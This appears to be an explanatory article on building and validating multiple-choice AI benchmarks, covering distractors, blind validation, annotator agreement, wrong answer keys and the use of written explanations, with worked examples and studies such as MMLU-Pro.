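# Human-annotated multiple-choice benchmarks: distractors, explanations, annotator agreement and the validity of answer keys

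## The parts of a benchmark question and the people who make it

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of test data and a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Each entry in the test data pairs an input with the output the makers want, called the "gold" or "ground truth" output. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the input is a question with several options, and the gold output is usually a single letter.

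Such tests have influenced AI research for decades. In 1987 a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012 an image benchmark, ImageNet, set off the present boom in neural networks, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. Most attention has since moved to language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some questions and 18.5% used only multiple choice. In their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching, which gives credit only if a response is identical to the stored answer.

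The value of a score depends on who chose the stored answers and who checked those choices.

### One item and its parts

An item is one benchmark question with its options, its answer key and any explanation. Here is an invented one, from school physics:

*A sealed container holds an ideal gas. The gas warms from 27 °C to 127 °C. What happens to its pressure?*

- A. It rises to about 4.7 times its starting value.
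- B. It rises to about 1.33 times its starting value.
- C. It stays the same.
- D. It falls to about 0.75 times its starting value.

*Answer key:* B.

*Explanation:* At constant volume, the pressure of an ideal gas is proportional to its absolute temperature. 27 °C is 300 K and 127 °C is 400 K, so the pressure rises by a factor of 400/300, or about 1.33.

The text above the options is the stem. The answer key is the option the benchmark scores as correct. The other three options are distractors, which the writer intends to be wrong but attractive to someone who lacks the tested knowledge. A person who divides the Celsius temperatures (127/27 is about 4.7) would choose option A, and one who inverts the ratio would choose D. The explanation, which some papers call a rationale, gives the written reasons for the key.

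*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the same parts in symbols. An item has a stem *q* and a set of choices *C*. The test-taker must pick the best answer *a* from *C*, and the other choices are the distractors. The best answer only has to be clearly better than the other choices. Option B meets this standard even though it is a rounded figure and so, strictly, slightly false.

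### From writer to adjudicator

An annotator is anyone who writes, answers, labels or checks items. The first annotator to work on an item is its writer, and the next is a validator, who checks an item someone else wrote. In blind validation, the validator sees only the stem and the options, answers the question, and then learns whether the answer matches the key.

Suppose that two validators answer the gas question blind. One picks B. The other picks C and notes that a cylinder with a freely sliding piston is also a sealed container, and that if the gas can push the piston out, its pressure need not change. The item then goes to an adjudicator, who decides when annotators disagree. The adjudicator accepts the objection because the explanation begins "At constant volume" but the stem never mentions volume. The adjudicator could discard the item, but it is easy to repair by changing "a sealed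 container" to "a sealed, rigid container". The new wording goes through a second validation round, and both validators choose B.

If the second validator had seen the key and explanation at the start, they might well have read "sealed" the way the writer did and passed the item, which is the reason for having validators work without them at first.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell how a fictional character would act, given that character's memories. Language models drafted candidate responses, and three researchers compared them without knowing which model had written each one. A draft was accepted without further review only if all three researchers approved it unchanged. Otherwise, a senior professor chose, edited or rewrote a response, or dropped the case. The distractors were other characters' responses to the same situation. A separate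 team of four then audited 176 of the 673 finished items. Three of them answered without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed option on 157 items, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. The fourth member reviewed those 19 and upheld every key.

Results like that are reassuring, though high agreement with the key is easier to interpret than low agreement. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight experts answered a sample of 600 questions blind, and at least five of them chose the keyed answer on 94.0%. Three PhD-level annotators who had not helped audit the items during construction answered 300 questions from *OmniVCBench* (2026), which asks about figures from cell-biology papers. They matched the key on 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7% of the questions. Hard questions or faulty keys could produce figures like these, and the percentages alone are not enough to identify the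 cause.

In some checks, reviewers can see the answer. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, independent specialists read each question with its answer and worked solution, and the question was discarded if writer and reviewer could not agree. This lets the reviewer check each step of the reasoning, but it does not show whether a competent reader would have reached the answer unaided.

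Papers on benchmarks often call this mutual checking of labels "cross-validation", which is likely to mislead readers who know the term from statistics. Statisticians use it for splitting a dataset into portions, fitting a model on some and testing it on the rest, to estimate how well the model will predict new cases. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark about errors in scientific reasoning, uses "double cross-validation" to mean checking between annotators. Three annotators label each solution and write down the cause of any error. If they are not unanimous, each sees the others' conflicting labels and reasons and can reconsider. If they still hold three different views, the solution is removed from the dataset.

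### How a model's answer becomes a score

To test a model, an evaluator sends it the stem and the options and asks for a choice. The model replies in text, and a program extracts the chosen letter and compares it with the key. The usual score is accuracy, the number of matches divided by the number of items. With four options, blind guessing gives about 25%, and the models in *HEART-Bench* stayed near that level when they had no access to the characters' memories. Guessing can score higher if the keys cluster on one letter, so *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, spreads the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D.

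Some replies contain no readable choice, and benchmarks treat these differently. Peng and colleagues count them as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading, passes them to a second model to interpret and excludes any that remain unclear from the calculation. The rule can change a score considerably. A model that picks the key on 70 of 100 items, picks a distractor on 20, and replies unreadably on 10 scores 70% under the first rule. Under the second, if the ten replies stay unreadable, it scores 70 out of 90, or 78%. Human scores are affected too. The weakest of the three annotators in *OmniVCBench* left 17 questions unanswered and scored 55.3%, but would have scored 58.7% if the blanks had not counted.

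Accuracy also discards information about which distractor a model chose. In the gas item, answer A comes from failing to convert to absolute temperature and answer D from reversing the relation, yet both score zero. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the answers of 189 models to 31,554 items. Their statistical model predicted unseen responses more accurately when it used the option chosen than when it used only whether the answer was right or wrong.

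The scoring program treats the key as correct and does not use the explanation, the validators' notes or the adjudicator's judgment. If the key is wrong, the program denies the point to a model that reasons correctly and awards it to one that repeats the writer's mistake.

Leaving answer keys unchanged after release keeps scores from different years comparable, but benchmark makers leave them alone more than this requires. Labels are "frozen at release", Land and Bikel (2026) write in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their material from earlier ones. Audits have since found wrong keys in well-known benchmarks, so it isn't safe to assume that a released key is correct.

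### Where items come from

Benchmark questions that aren't copied from older benchmarks or written by language models come mainly from existing exams, paid crowd workers and recruited experts. Of the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited, four came from student exams and five from crowd workers. Of the other three, one came from a model, one from the researchers themselves and one from experts working with a model.

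Benchmark makers can take well-written questions from existing exams, but they still have to check whether the answer key is right, whether models have already seen the questions, and whether a test for students suits a machine. In the *BenchMarker* audit, exam items had far fewer writing flaws than items from crowd workers or automatic methods, but more of them appeared online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. Exam keys can also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. On one high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice questions had wrong keys. A test for students may also be a poor fit for models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic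 easy, so a good score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for small payments, can produce large numbers of questions and judgements cheaply, but they miss problems that take specialist knowledge to see. Balepur and colleagues chose not to use them to rate the quality of questions, citing earlier work in which crowd workers disagreed with experts 25% of the time. Experienced annotators can cost far more. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), whose questions can have several correct options, collected five opinions per question on whether the wording was clear, at a little over a cent each. It paid three experienced annotators $35 an hour or more to check the answers.

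Recruited experts can readily write difficult, specialised questions because they already have the knowledge, but few other people can catch their slips and habits of thought. Using experts also costs more and takes longer than the alternatives. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, 17 annotators with graduate degrees spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking material that yielded 449 questions, or a little over two hours of review per question kept.

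Someone has to check the questions, whatever their origin, but often there is no sign that anyone did. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

### Reliability and validity

Checking can establish reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated labelling or testing gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how a score is interpreted. Researchers usually estimate the reliability of labels from how often annotators agree, sometimes with a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

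Labels can be highly reliable and still wrong. Reno, Nevada, is some 86 miles west of Los Angeles, as Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* Most people say it is east, because most of Nevada lies east of most of California. Five annotators who share the usual mental map would probably all answer "east", and would probably give the same answer a month later. A benchmark that took its key from them would mark every correct answer to this question wrong. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not help, because someone has to check the answer against a map.

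A wrong answer key scores a given answer the same way on every run, so retesting will not reveal the error. It lowers the validity of the score without affecting its reliability.

Validity also differs from reliability in what it applies to. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that specialists in educational measurement apply validity to a proposed interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A high score on a hundred items like the gas question may be good evidence that a model can solve textbook gas problems but weak evidence that it understands thermodynamics.

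### The claims behind a score

When somebody reads a correct answer as a sign of ability, they rely on a chain of three claims:

1. The question, as written, has one best answer.
2. The answer key is that answer.
3. Choosing it shows the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

Each of these claims can fail for the gas item. The first claim failed in the first draft because a sliding piston made C defensible. If the writer had fixed the stem but entered A as the key, the first claim would hold and the second would fail. Even with a correct stem and key, a model might earn the point without working out anything about gases, because it had seen the same question and its answer, B, on a tutoring site.

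Reynolds quotes a maxim from the measurement theorist Michael Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Small losses at each link also add up. If 40 of 1,000 items have no single best answer, 30 others have a wrong key, and the model has memorised another 100, a correct answer means what the benchmark's makers intended on only 830 items, even though no single fault affects more than a tenth of the total.

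Blind validation by competent people gives direct evidence for the first two claims, because validators tend to disagree with each other when a stem is ambiguous and to agree on a different answer when the key is mistyped. It gives much weaker evidence for the third. If a person reaches B by converting to kelvin, that shows the item can be solved that way, but human agreement cannot show whether a model solved it that way.

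## Writing distractors

A good distractor attracts people who lack the tested knowledge or skill, but an expert cannot defend it as an answer. An option that nobody picks has no effect on scores, and one that an expert can defend gives the item a second right answer, which the benchmark marks as wrong.

Writers can easily damage the second condition while trying to improve the first. Take the gas item again, with its stem repaired to describe a sealed, rigid container. Option D, where the pressure falls to 0.75 times its starting value, is a weak distractor, because most people know that heating a closed container raises the pressure inside. Suppose the writer replaces it with this:

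- D. It rises by a factor that depends on the starting pressure.

The new option is far more tempting. The stem gives no starting pressure, so a student who doesn't know the gas law may well think that a number is missing. A physicist would reject the option, because the absolute pressure rises by a third whatever its starting value. But engineers often read pressure from a gauge that shows only the excess over the surrounding air. If the container starts at 2 atmospheres, it ends at 2.67, and the gauge reading rises from 1 to 1.67, a factor of 1.67. If it starts at 3 atmospheres, it ends at 4, and the reading rises from 2 to 3, a factor of 1.5. For anyone who works with gauges, option D is therefore true. Someone who noticed the problem could fix the item by changing "pressure" to "absolute pressure" in the stem.

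### Item-writing rules

Teachers and exam boards faced these problems long before AI researchers did. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, set out 31 guidelines, mainly for classroom tests, and compared them with the advice in 27 textbooks and the results of 27 research studies and reviews published since 1990.

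Haladyna and colleagues' rules include making all distractors plausible and basing them on students' typical errors. The gas item's original distractors A and D follow the second rule, since each comes from a particular mistake with the formula. Other rules concern clues that help a test-taker find the key without the tested knowledge. Words such as "always" and "never" tend to give away a wrong option, because few statements hold without exception. The key can be easy to spot if it repeats a distinctive word from the stem, is the only option that fits the stem grammatically, or stands out in some other way. Absurd options also help a guesser, who can rule them out and choose from fewer.

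Many of these rules rest mainly on agreement among textbook writers, and researchers have tested only a few in experiments. The best-studied question is how many options an item should have.

Balepur and colleagues applied rules of this kind to AI benchmarks in their *BenchMarker* audit. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) argues for adopting them more widely. It calls for distractors that are truly wrong, offer no shortcuts to the key and are not too easy to rule out. It also suggests that models could do part of the checking, and gives an example in which OpenAI's o1 applied educators' criteria to a faulty question from MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Because model judges also make mistakes, it favours checking by people and models together.

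### Distractor analysis

Once people have taken a test, their answers show which distractors worked. The table gives invented results for 100 people who answered a version of the gas item that included the tempting new option D and didn't mention absolute pressure. The item was part of a longer test, and scores on the rest of the test averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Option | Share choosing it | Their mean score on the rest of the test | Correlation between choosing it and that score |
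|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 45 | −0.56 |
| B (key) | 50% | 64 | 0.27 |
| C | 2% | 50 | −0.10 |
| D | 24% | 67.5 | 0.28 |

The analyst first looks at the share of test-takers who chose each option. Song and Park (2026) report in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* that, under standard guidelines, each distractor should attract around 5% of test-takers. The exception is items that more than 90% of people answer correctly, since three distractors cannot then all reach 5%. Option C attracts only 2%, so it barely works as a distractor.

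Next comes the correlation between choosing an option and doing well on the rest of the test. If a share *p* of the test-takers choose an option and their mean score is *M*, the correlation in this example is

(*M* − 60) / 15 × √(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For option A, this is (45 − 60) / 15 × √(0.24 / 0.76), or −0.56. The score leaves out the gas item, because otherwise getting it right would raise the total and inflate the correlation for the key. A key should have a positive correlation and a distractor a negative one, since stronger test-takers should be more likely to find the right answer. Option A behaves as a distractor should, because it draws many people and most of them are weaker test-takers.

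Option D draws as many people as A, but they are the strongest group in the table, ahead even of those who chose the key. The key might be wrong, D might also be right, or the stem might support two readings. The item might also be sound, with D attracting people who know enough to be misled by it. The response data can't distinguish these explanations, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the item. Land and Bikel ran into the same limit with AI models as the test-takers. On some items, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible distractor, which looks the same in the response data as a wrong key.

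Researchers can test the distractors in classroom questions by collecting students' answers. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) gave students 40 questions on Python, databases and machine learning, and used their choices to calculate how plausible each set of distractors was and how well it separated strong students from weak ones. Benchmark makers rarely have answers from large numbers of people, so Song and Park looked for substitutes in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

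Normalised residual entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options other than its most probable one. It is 0 when one of those options has all the remaining probability and 1 when they share it equally. If a model gives 70% to its most probable option, 28% to another and 1% to each of the other two, the value is about 0.27. Averages for four benchmarks ranged from 0.488 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, to 0.572 on ARC, which consists of school science questions.

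The measure is a poor guide to individual distractors. Three distractors with 10% each score 1, but so do three with 0.1% each, which the model is very unlikely to choose. Values for individual items also barely correlated between models, so Song and Park use the measure only to compare whole benchmarks.

They got a clearer result by replacing the distractors with the names of cities in 1,000 items from each benchmark and testing three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With the questions and keys unchanged, average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU and from 73.3% to 98.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Relevance alone was nearly always enough for these small models to pick out the correct option, so most of the difficulty of these items must come from their distractors.

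### The number of options and the guessing floor

The guessing floor is the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options, 20% with five and 10% with ten. These figures apply only if the guesser finds every option equally believable, which is not true of an item with distractors that nobody picks. If one distractor in a four-option item fools nobody, a guesser chooses among the other three options and is right a third of the time. The same is true of a ten-option item with seven absurd distractors, even though its nominal floor is 10%.

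The following table shows what this does to the scores of two imaginary models that guess whenever they don't know the answer.

| Options per item | Guessing floor | Score of a model that knows 60% of the answers | Score of a model that knows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all believable | 25% | 70.0% | 96.3% |
| 5, all believable | 20% | 68.0% | 96.0% |
| 10, all believable | 10% | 64.0% | 95.5% |
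| 10, only 3 believable | 33% | 73.3% | 96.7% |

Going from four believable options to ten lowers the weaker model's score by six points and the stronger model's by less than one. If only three of the ten are believable, both models score higher than with four believable options.

Exam writers have struggled to write enough effective distractors for even four or five options. Haladyna and Downing (1993), in *How Many Options Is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, counted the distractors that performed acceptably in three testing programs and found that items seldom had more than three useful options, including the key.

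Later research supports using fewer distractors. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) reviewed 27 articles published over 80 years. It found that cutting items from five or four options to three had little or no average effect on their difficulty, on how well they separated strong from weak test-takers, or on the reliability of scores. Shorter items also take less time, so a test can include more of them and cover more of the subject. Rodriguez accepted the earlier advice to write as many plausible distractors as feasible, but added that "in most cases, only three are feasible", meaning three options in all (quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?*, 2018).

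The argument about time applies less to AI models, which can answer thousands of long questions without tiring. Good distractors are still hard to find, though, and every added option might accidentally be a second right answer. If each distractor independently has a 2% chance of being defensible as correct, an item with three distractors has about a 6% chance of containing at least one such distractor, and an item with nine has about a 17% chance.

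### MMLU-Pro's expansion from four options to ten

AI researchers have nevertheless moved towards more options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder successor to MMLU because the top models were all scoring around 86% to 87%. They suspected that with only three distractors, models could find shortcuts to the answer. They removed questions that most of a group of small models could answer, then added new ones from a website of science and engineering problems and from two other datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.

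The website and TheoremQA supplied problems without options, so OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo first wrote three distractors for each. The researchers then gave the model four-option questions with their keys and asked for six more options per question that were "plausible but incorrect". A good distractor must be both, but only a later check could show whether the model's options were.

In the first phase of that check, human experts verified the answers and removed unsuitable questions. In the second, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro searched the options for "false negatives", meaning right answers that were marked as wrong, and experts reviewed the options it flagged. They recorded 2,266 cases, 1,953 of them in questions from MMLU. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions, so there was nearly one case for every five questions kept.

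The experts deleted these options without replacing them. As a result, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study that used the dataset for training, found that those questions have between three and nine options. Random guessing would therefore score about 11%. Guessing would probably score higher in practice, because some options are plainly filler and can be ruled out. Wang and colleagues' worked examples include a physics question about how much more light a telescope gathers than the eye, and its tenth option is "N/A".

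Deleting bad distractors was sensible, and better than insisting on ten, but the method for finding them was weak. The prompt limited Gemini to a single letter per question, so a second correct answer could go unnoticed whenever Gemini chose the keyed answer.

Land and Bikel found a likely example in a virology question that asks for the most common way a virus kills a cell. The key is that it "induces apoptosis via caspases", meaning that it triggers the cell's programmed self-destruction, which enzymes called caspases carry out. In MMLU, the question had three distractors and no obvious problem. The expansion added option H, "Causes the cell to explode through rapid replication". This describes lysis, the bursting of the cell, which Land and Bikel say is equally well cited as the most common mechanism. They classed the item as having no single defensible key.

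The stem partly explains what went wrong. When a question asks which of several real mechanisms is most common, the most plausible alternative is another real mechanism, and a model asked for plausible options is likely to supply one. The new distractor exposed a disagreement among textbooks that the four-option version had hidden.

A second item, with a plainer fault, asks how far prey travels along its curved path after a hawk drops it from a height of 180 metres. The original problem in SciBench has the correct answer, 209.1 metres. After the expansion to ten options, that answer was option F, a distractor, and the key was 198.7 metres. Both faults then passed into JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers. Land and Bikel found them there while looking for items that strong models tended to get wrong. They list six such knowledge items in JudgeBench, all from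 MMLU-Pro, and say that the errors typically came from the expansion.

Six items are too few to estimate an error rate for all of MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 questions that GPT-4o, the best model they tested, got wrong. The experts attributed only 2% of these errors to a wrong key. But they had no category for a distractor that was also right, so they may have counted some of those cases as failures of reasoning or knowledge.

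GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but the drop doesn't prove that MMLU-Pro's new distractors are good, because the questions changed along with the options. Two other results are more encouraging. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 9 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 1 on MMLU, and rewording the prompt typically moved scores by about 2 points instead of 4 or 5. The change in questions could also explain part of these improvements.

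In a more recent experiment, *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) kept 12,000 five-option Turkish exam questions fixed and gave each one five more options, copied from other questions in the same section. A language model selected these options from a list of candidates. It was told to avoid options that were also correct, but it had to choose five even if all the candidates were poor.

For 981 of the questions, Bayram could compare the same model's answers with and without the borrowed options. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses cannot account for the drop. The usual adjustment for guessing, with accuracy *a* and *k* options, is

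(*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

It changes the two scores to 92.1% and 81.2%, slightly further apart than before. The model got 115 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with five options, and on 102 of them it switched to a borrowed option.

The pattern of losses suggests that many of these options were correct answers, so not all of the added difficulty was useful. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions with negative stems, such as "Which of these is not...?", and by only 5.9 points on the rest. For example, a question might ask which substance is not a noble gas, with oxygen as the key and helium, neon, argon and krypton as distractors. Almost any substance borrowed from another chemistry question, such as sulphur or iron, would also be correct. Song and Park had the same problem with their city names. Of the 30 items that models still failed after the swap, 15 had negative stems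 that the cities satisfied.

Human checks of 200 of the Turkish questions are consistent with this. Reviewers found more than one right answer in 47 questions in one set of judgements and in 31 in the other, although 25 of those 31 remained unresolved. The two sets were not independent, and the records do not fully show what tools the reviewers used, so the true rate is uncertain. The paired comparison is also limited because the order of the options changed along with their number. Bayram does not recommend using the ten-option scores to rank models.

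### Experts, crowd workers and models as writers

Teachers have an advantage in writing distractors because they see students' mistakes every day, while crowd workers usually have to imagine them. Song and Park used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for unclear questions and options. It flagged 2.8% of the items in MMLU, which come largely from exams, and 18.4% of those in CommonsenseQA, which crowd workers wrote. The difference can't be attributed to the writers' skill alone, because questions about everyday life have fuzzier answers than exam questions. A person would also need to check whether the flagged items are actually unclear.

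Models can write almost any number of distractors, but the distractors vary less than their number suggests. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) gave several models the same questions and keys and asked for new distractors. The models' suggestions resembled one another and generally differed from those people had written. In *SuperGPQA* (2025), which covers 285 graduate disciplines, one of four models, picked at random, drafted each distractor, and an annotator double-checked it. Using four models may therefore give less variety than it appears to, which leaves more of the work to the annotator.

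Models' wrong answers can also serve as distractors, just as typical student errors do. Researchers created multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, using wrong answers collected from dozens of open models as options. The method failed where the software did not recognise that two answers were equivalent. Land and Bikel list 16 suspect items from the MATH version, each with two options that express the same answer in different notation, such as "20" and "20%".

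*SATA-BENCH*, whose questions have several right answers, drew its distractors at random from a pool. It then measured how close in meaning they were to the right answers and sampled questions from across the range to mix easy and hard ones. Closeness in meaning is a rough guide to how tempting an option is, but it is weak evidence of whether the option is wrong.

Other recent attempts to measure distractor quality also fail to show that the distractors are wrong. *D-GEN* (2025) trained a model to write distractors, then tested whether other models ranked in the same order and were about as uncertain with the new options as with the original ones. A distractor that was also right could pass both tests, since it too would make models uncertain. For *SciCustom* (2026), a system that generates science tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 500 generated questions out of ten. The distractors averaged 7.9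 for scientific plausibility and 8.7 for resistance to elimination by superficial clues. When Claude saw the options and a simplified question without the supporting scientific material, its accuracy fell to 22%, close to random guessing. This is good evidence that the options do not give away the key, but no evidence that the distractors are wrong, because extra right answers would also have lowered Claude's accuracy.

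Judging whether a distractor is indefensible requires subject knowledge, and even experts find it hard. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on UK public health guidance, two experts judged whether each of 150 model-written questions was valid. One possible fault was a distractor as correct as the key. The experts agreed on 81% of the questions, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.39 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). They had trouble deciding how much ambiguity a valid question could contain and how clearly its distractors had to differ from the key. A third expert helped settle the disagreements.

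## What written explanations add

It is easier to judge whether a distractor is clearly wrong when its writer has said why. Many written explanations leave this out. The one for the gas item argues only for the key, so a validator could agree with every word and still miss the trouble with the tempting option D, "It rises by a factor that depends on the starting pressure." Suppose the writer also had to reject each distractor:

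- A comes from dividing the Celsius temperatures, but the gas law needs temperatures in kelvin.
- C would require the gas to expand, and a rigid container prevents that.
- D is wrong because the pressure rises by a third whatever its starting value.

An engineer who reads the last line can immediately object that it holds for absolute pressure but not for a gauge reading. The writer might even notice this while writing it.

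An explanation that argues only for the key is incomplete, because the key has to be clearly better than the other options. For MMLU-Pro's virology item, a biologist could write a faultless explanation of how viruses trigger a cell's self-destruction, and lysis would still be just as good an answer.

### Four uses of an explanation

Benchmark makers can use explanations to make the question writer justify the keyed answer, give a validator something to check, show why two annotators disagree, and help whoever repairs the item later. These uses call for different kinds of explanation.

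To justify a key properly, a writer has to give reasons specific to the item and explain why each distractor is wrong. A remark such as "the answer follows from the passage" takes no thought and would fit almost any question.

A validator needs the steps of the reasoning and the facts behind them, and has to read them rather than just check that the explanation arrives at the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a test in which eight language models checked worked solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Once they had the answer, the models flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the previously passed solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. People may do better than these models, but when the conclusion matches the key, they too can find the error only by checking the working.

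When annotators disagree, their own explanations are more useful than a polished defence of the answer key, which gives only one side. In the gas example, the validator who chose C mentioned a sliding piston, so the adjudicator could see that the two validators had pictured different containers. Some datasets collect explanations from every annotator. In VariErr NLI, for example, four annotators explained every label they chose, according to *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026).

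Someone who repairs an item years later needs to know what the writer assumed and where the facts came from. If MMLU-Pro's hawk problem had been stored with a calculation ending in 209.1 metres, anyone who compared that result with the key would have seen that the key was wrong.

Explanations written for another purpose may need a lot of work before they can be used to repair a benchmark. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes turning people's explanations of factual errors, from a dataset called DeFacto, into precise error labels. The researchers could use 25% of the explanations unchanged. Another 48% needed fairly simple editing, and the remaining 27% needed expert annotators. The explanations also often omitted errors. When people reviewed further errors suggested by a language model, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

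### Early datasets with explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The 6,325 crowd workers saw each pair's label, highlighted the words they thought justified it, and then used those words in an explanation. Browser checks rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence.

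The e-SNLI researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit when a worker had supplied only some of the reasons needed. They found recurring templates, such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", with both sentences copied in full. After they searched the full dataset for these templates, workers had to redo 11% of the explanations. The final error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only one reason. *NILE* (2020), which trained a later system on e-SNLI, still dropped every explanation that contained either sentence in full.

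These checks tested whether an explanation supported its label, but not whether the label was correct. In one published example, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second describes a man touching a truck. The worker could see that the label was entailment, and explained it by writing that leaning over the truck "implies that he is touching it". But a person can lean over a truck without touching it.

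CommonsenseQA has two sets of crowdsourced explanations, CoS-E from 2019 and ECQA from 2021. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) notes that ECQA's explanations also cover why the wrong options are wrong. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reproduces an item that shows the difference: "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?" The correct answer is "meow", and the distractors are "sleep all day", "shed fur", "see king" and "live many years". The CoS-E explanation is that the cat is a small carnivorous mammal, which is true but irrelevant to the answer.

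The ECQA explanation is that a cat communicates by meowing, and not by sleeping all day, shedding fur or living many years, but the question doesn't ask how a cat communicates. Cats do shed fur and live for years, so the worker could reject those options only by adding a condition that the stem lacks. An alert validator could tell what to fix from this clumsy explanation, but not from the one in CoS-E.

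### Whether requiring explanations improves items

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial to test the plausible idea that writers who must explain their questions write better ones. Crowd workers read a passage and wrote two four-option questions about it. A baseline group did only that, while a justification group also wrote one to three sentences per question explaining the reasoning needed to find the answer and what made the question challenging.

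Workers in the other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote in several rounds. They received feedback after each round, and only the better writers advanced to the next. Experts graded the work in one group. In the other, crowd workers who had done well in the first round took over most of the grading. Only 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

Other crowd workers then answered the questions, and the researchers discarded any question that had no majority answer or that most people called invalid. They compared people with two language models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, using only questions on which all the annotators agreed, so that ambiguous questions would not be mistaken for difficult ones.

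| Group | Questions written | Discarded | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA | RoBERTa's accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | 4.2% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | 69.9% |
| Justification | 1,534 | 6.3% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | 57.9% |
| Crowd feedback | 1,600 | 3.5% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 57.7% |
| Expert feedback | 1,580 | 5.1% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | 52.0% |

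Justifications did not make the questions harder for either model or make more of them usable. The justification group had the highest share of discarded questions, though the differences are small. Expert feedback roughly doubled people's lead over both models, but it cost $3.76 a question, compared with $1.75 for the baseline and $2 with justifications.

The results in the last column are more favorable to justifications. They show the accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that saw the passage and the options but not the question, and so had to rely on clues such as which option best matched the passage. Accuracy was 12 points lower for the justification group than for the baseline, so writing justifications may have led workers to leave fewer such clues. However, the baseline figure varied a good deal between runs, and a model that saw only the options did about equally well on all four sets.

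The trial has a serious weakness as a test of explanations in general, because many of the workers did not really write any. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were much better, and some discussed the distractors. Nangia and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to justifications as a stand-alone measure, without incentives to write good ones. They also did not require workers to reject every distractor, and they mainly measured how difficult the questions were for models that are now very old, not whether the keys were correct. The trial is good evidence against adding an explanation box and doing nothing else, but it does not show whether careful, option-by-option explanations help.

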